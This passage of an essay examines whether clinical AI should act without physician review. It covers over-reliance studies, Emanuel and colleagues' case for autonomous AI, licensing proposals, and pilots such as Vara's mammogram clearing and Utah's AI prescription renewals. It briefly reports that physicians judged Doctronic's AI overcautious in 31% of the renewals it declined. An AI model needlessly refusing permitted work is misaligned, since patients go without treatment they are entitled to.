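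Signs of reliability can also make clinicians less watchful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, a supporting citation reduced how often they kept their own answer from 92% to 35%. A hospital that left recommendations unchecked because they had good citations would therefore miss errors that physicians are more likely to accept.

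### The case for AI without a physician

If a tool is usually right and clinicians cannot find its errors, checking none of its recommendations may be best for patients on average. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this argument in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five tasks. These are getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatments that follow guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to do some, and maybe much, of this work alone by 2030.

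Two of the authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, an online medical company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The Khoslas' interests are a reason to look closely at how the authors chose and interpreted their evidence, most of which comes from other people's studies.

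Their main evidence is that, in pooled experiments, people who used an AI better than themselves usually did worse than the AI alone. They also cite studies of AI's abilities. Physicians who assessed 159 simulated consultations rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of them, and human physicians in 50%. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care.

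The insulin trial is the most relevant evidence because it involved real patients and an AI that influenced their treatment. But insulin dosing is a narrow task with a numerical target, and reaching a dose sooner does not show that patients had fewer complications. The authors acknowledge that most of the other evidence comes from simulations. They also mention studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, for example on cases with unusual features.

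The pooled experiments are a good reason not to let physicians override a better tool whenever they like. They are a much weaker reason to abandon selective checking, because participants could usually override any recommendation. In the worked example, checking every recommendation was worse than checking none, but checking 150 patients was better than either. The advantage would depend on whether a hospital could find a rule that works for choosing which recommendations to check, and there is still little evidence from real patients that one can.

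### The replies

The American Medical Association rejects the proposal. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that the association's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Whyte also doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The association represents physicians, so it has a professional interest in keeping them central. Its reply also does not address much of the argument, since Emanuel and his co-authors accept that people will have to do physical procedures. An AI that diagnosed chest pain more accurately could still leave the treatment to staff.

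The physician Sumant Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps of care, but patients have not always benefited. Many studies in which AI beats physicians measure such steps, such as whether the AI chose the recommended test. Before AI replaces physicians, including those who use AI, he wants trials in real clinics that compare patients' health, their experience and any unintended harm.

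Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, in which better treatment plans did not clearly reduce treatment failures. The trial supports his general point, but its clinicians ignored many safe alerts, so Emanuel and his co-authors could reply that the AI might have done better without the clinicians. Hospitals have hardly any way to test that possibility. Insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, epocrates notes in a summary of the proposal, and liability rules assume that somebody is supervising.

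### Licensing an AI like a physician

Emanuel had already helped to propose a way to permit such care. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which he published with Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter in April 2026, suggests that an AI should need a licence before it makes decisions about patients without a clinician reviewing each case. Wachter does not share Emanuel's later view of where this leads. He has argued that physicians with AI will provide the best care, and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

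Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed well, it would receive a licence for particular tasks in that setting. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe. The licence would last one or two years, and a new federal office would oversee the system.

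The exams would be the weakest part of the test, because a model can answer written questions well and still fail on a hospital's own patients. The supervised period could reveal such failures, but only if it included enough patients with rare conditions and lasted long enough to show what happened to them. Bergman also wants each hospital to test the AI on its own patients. The proposal would, in effect, shift checking from individual recommendations to the whole system, as the "systemic trustee" wants.

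Physicians also change slowly, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight, so renewing an AI's licence every year or two would not be enough unless each new version also had to pass. Other bodies are considering similar ideas. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, and ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model law for American states, would make autonomous AI a recognised type of healthcare provider.

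### Where AI may already act alone

A few health systems already allow AI to act without a clinician. The earliest example in medical imaging was IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage in people with diabetes. In September 2026, the Vara program received European certification for breast screening. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, it may now report a mammogram without a radiologist if it classifies the mammogram as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others.

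The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara's makers estimate about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and that European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one. Letting the program clear mammograms alone could therefore save radiologists a lot of work. The main danger is that it confidently labels a cancer as normal. Nobody will then look at the image, and the woman may not find out until she has symptoms or returns for her next screening. The company monitors the threshold at each site and watches for changes in equipment, which should catch some faults earlier.

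Utah is trying autonomous AI in treatment. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has processed renewals of about 190 common drugs. It cannot issue new prescriptions or renew controlled substances. In the first phase, which was still under way in August, a physician had to approve every renewal. In the second phase, the company will check a 10% sample of renewals.

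Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case, which raised the agreement rate to 97%. But nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. When the AI declined to renew, physicians considered it overcautious in 31% of cases.

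Agreement with physicians also does not prove that patients benefit. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence that patients were better off. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objected that a renewal often requires judgement about the individual, such as whether side effects have appeared or a blood test is overdue. An AI can ask about both, but a patient may not recognise a side effect that a doctor would notice.

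A second Utah pilot extends AI prescribing from renewals to initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne, but not tablets, and does not treat severe cases. A physician approves prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues them itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards, and later a physician will review only a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Much of the protection for patients comes from limiting which drugs and cases the AI can handle, since a wrong acne cream seldom does lasting harm.

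A draft Utah law of 24 November would define what counts as checking. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a clinician would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Reviewing a sample would not count, and neither would a review by someone with too little time or information. An AI that treats patients without such a review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Selective checking would apparently also need such an agreement if unreviewed recommendations took effect automatically.

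The draft's distinction is sensible. If 30 of 1,000 renewals are wrong, a 10% sample will find about three of them, and by then the patients may have taken the drug. But the draft would also treat a hasty review as no review, which would exclude much of what doctors do when they approve a long queue of recommendations.

### Whether clinicians stay able to check

Clinicians who mostly rely on AI may lose the skill they need when it fails. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

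The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to point out growths. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the analysis did not account for. A busier schedule could also have made the doctors less thorough. The study is a warning that skills might fade within months, and it needs repeating with other tasks.

A loss of this kind would matter mainly when the AI was unavailable or failed to recognise a growth, since AI otherwise helps doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopies. Selective checking could make the problem worse, because clinicians would see fewer cases and become less familiar with normal ones. New doctors might never acquire the skill.

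Emanuel and his co-authors expect the loss of skill to widen AI's lead over physicians, which strengthens their case for letting it work alone. But part of that lead would then exist because physicians had lost skill by relying on AI, and a hospital that later discovered a serious fault in the AI would have fewer clinicians able to take over. As a precaution, clinicians could diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's answer. The hospital needs such a sample anyway to find confident errors, and the clinicians would get regular practice without the AI.
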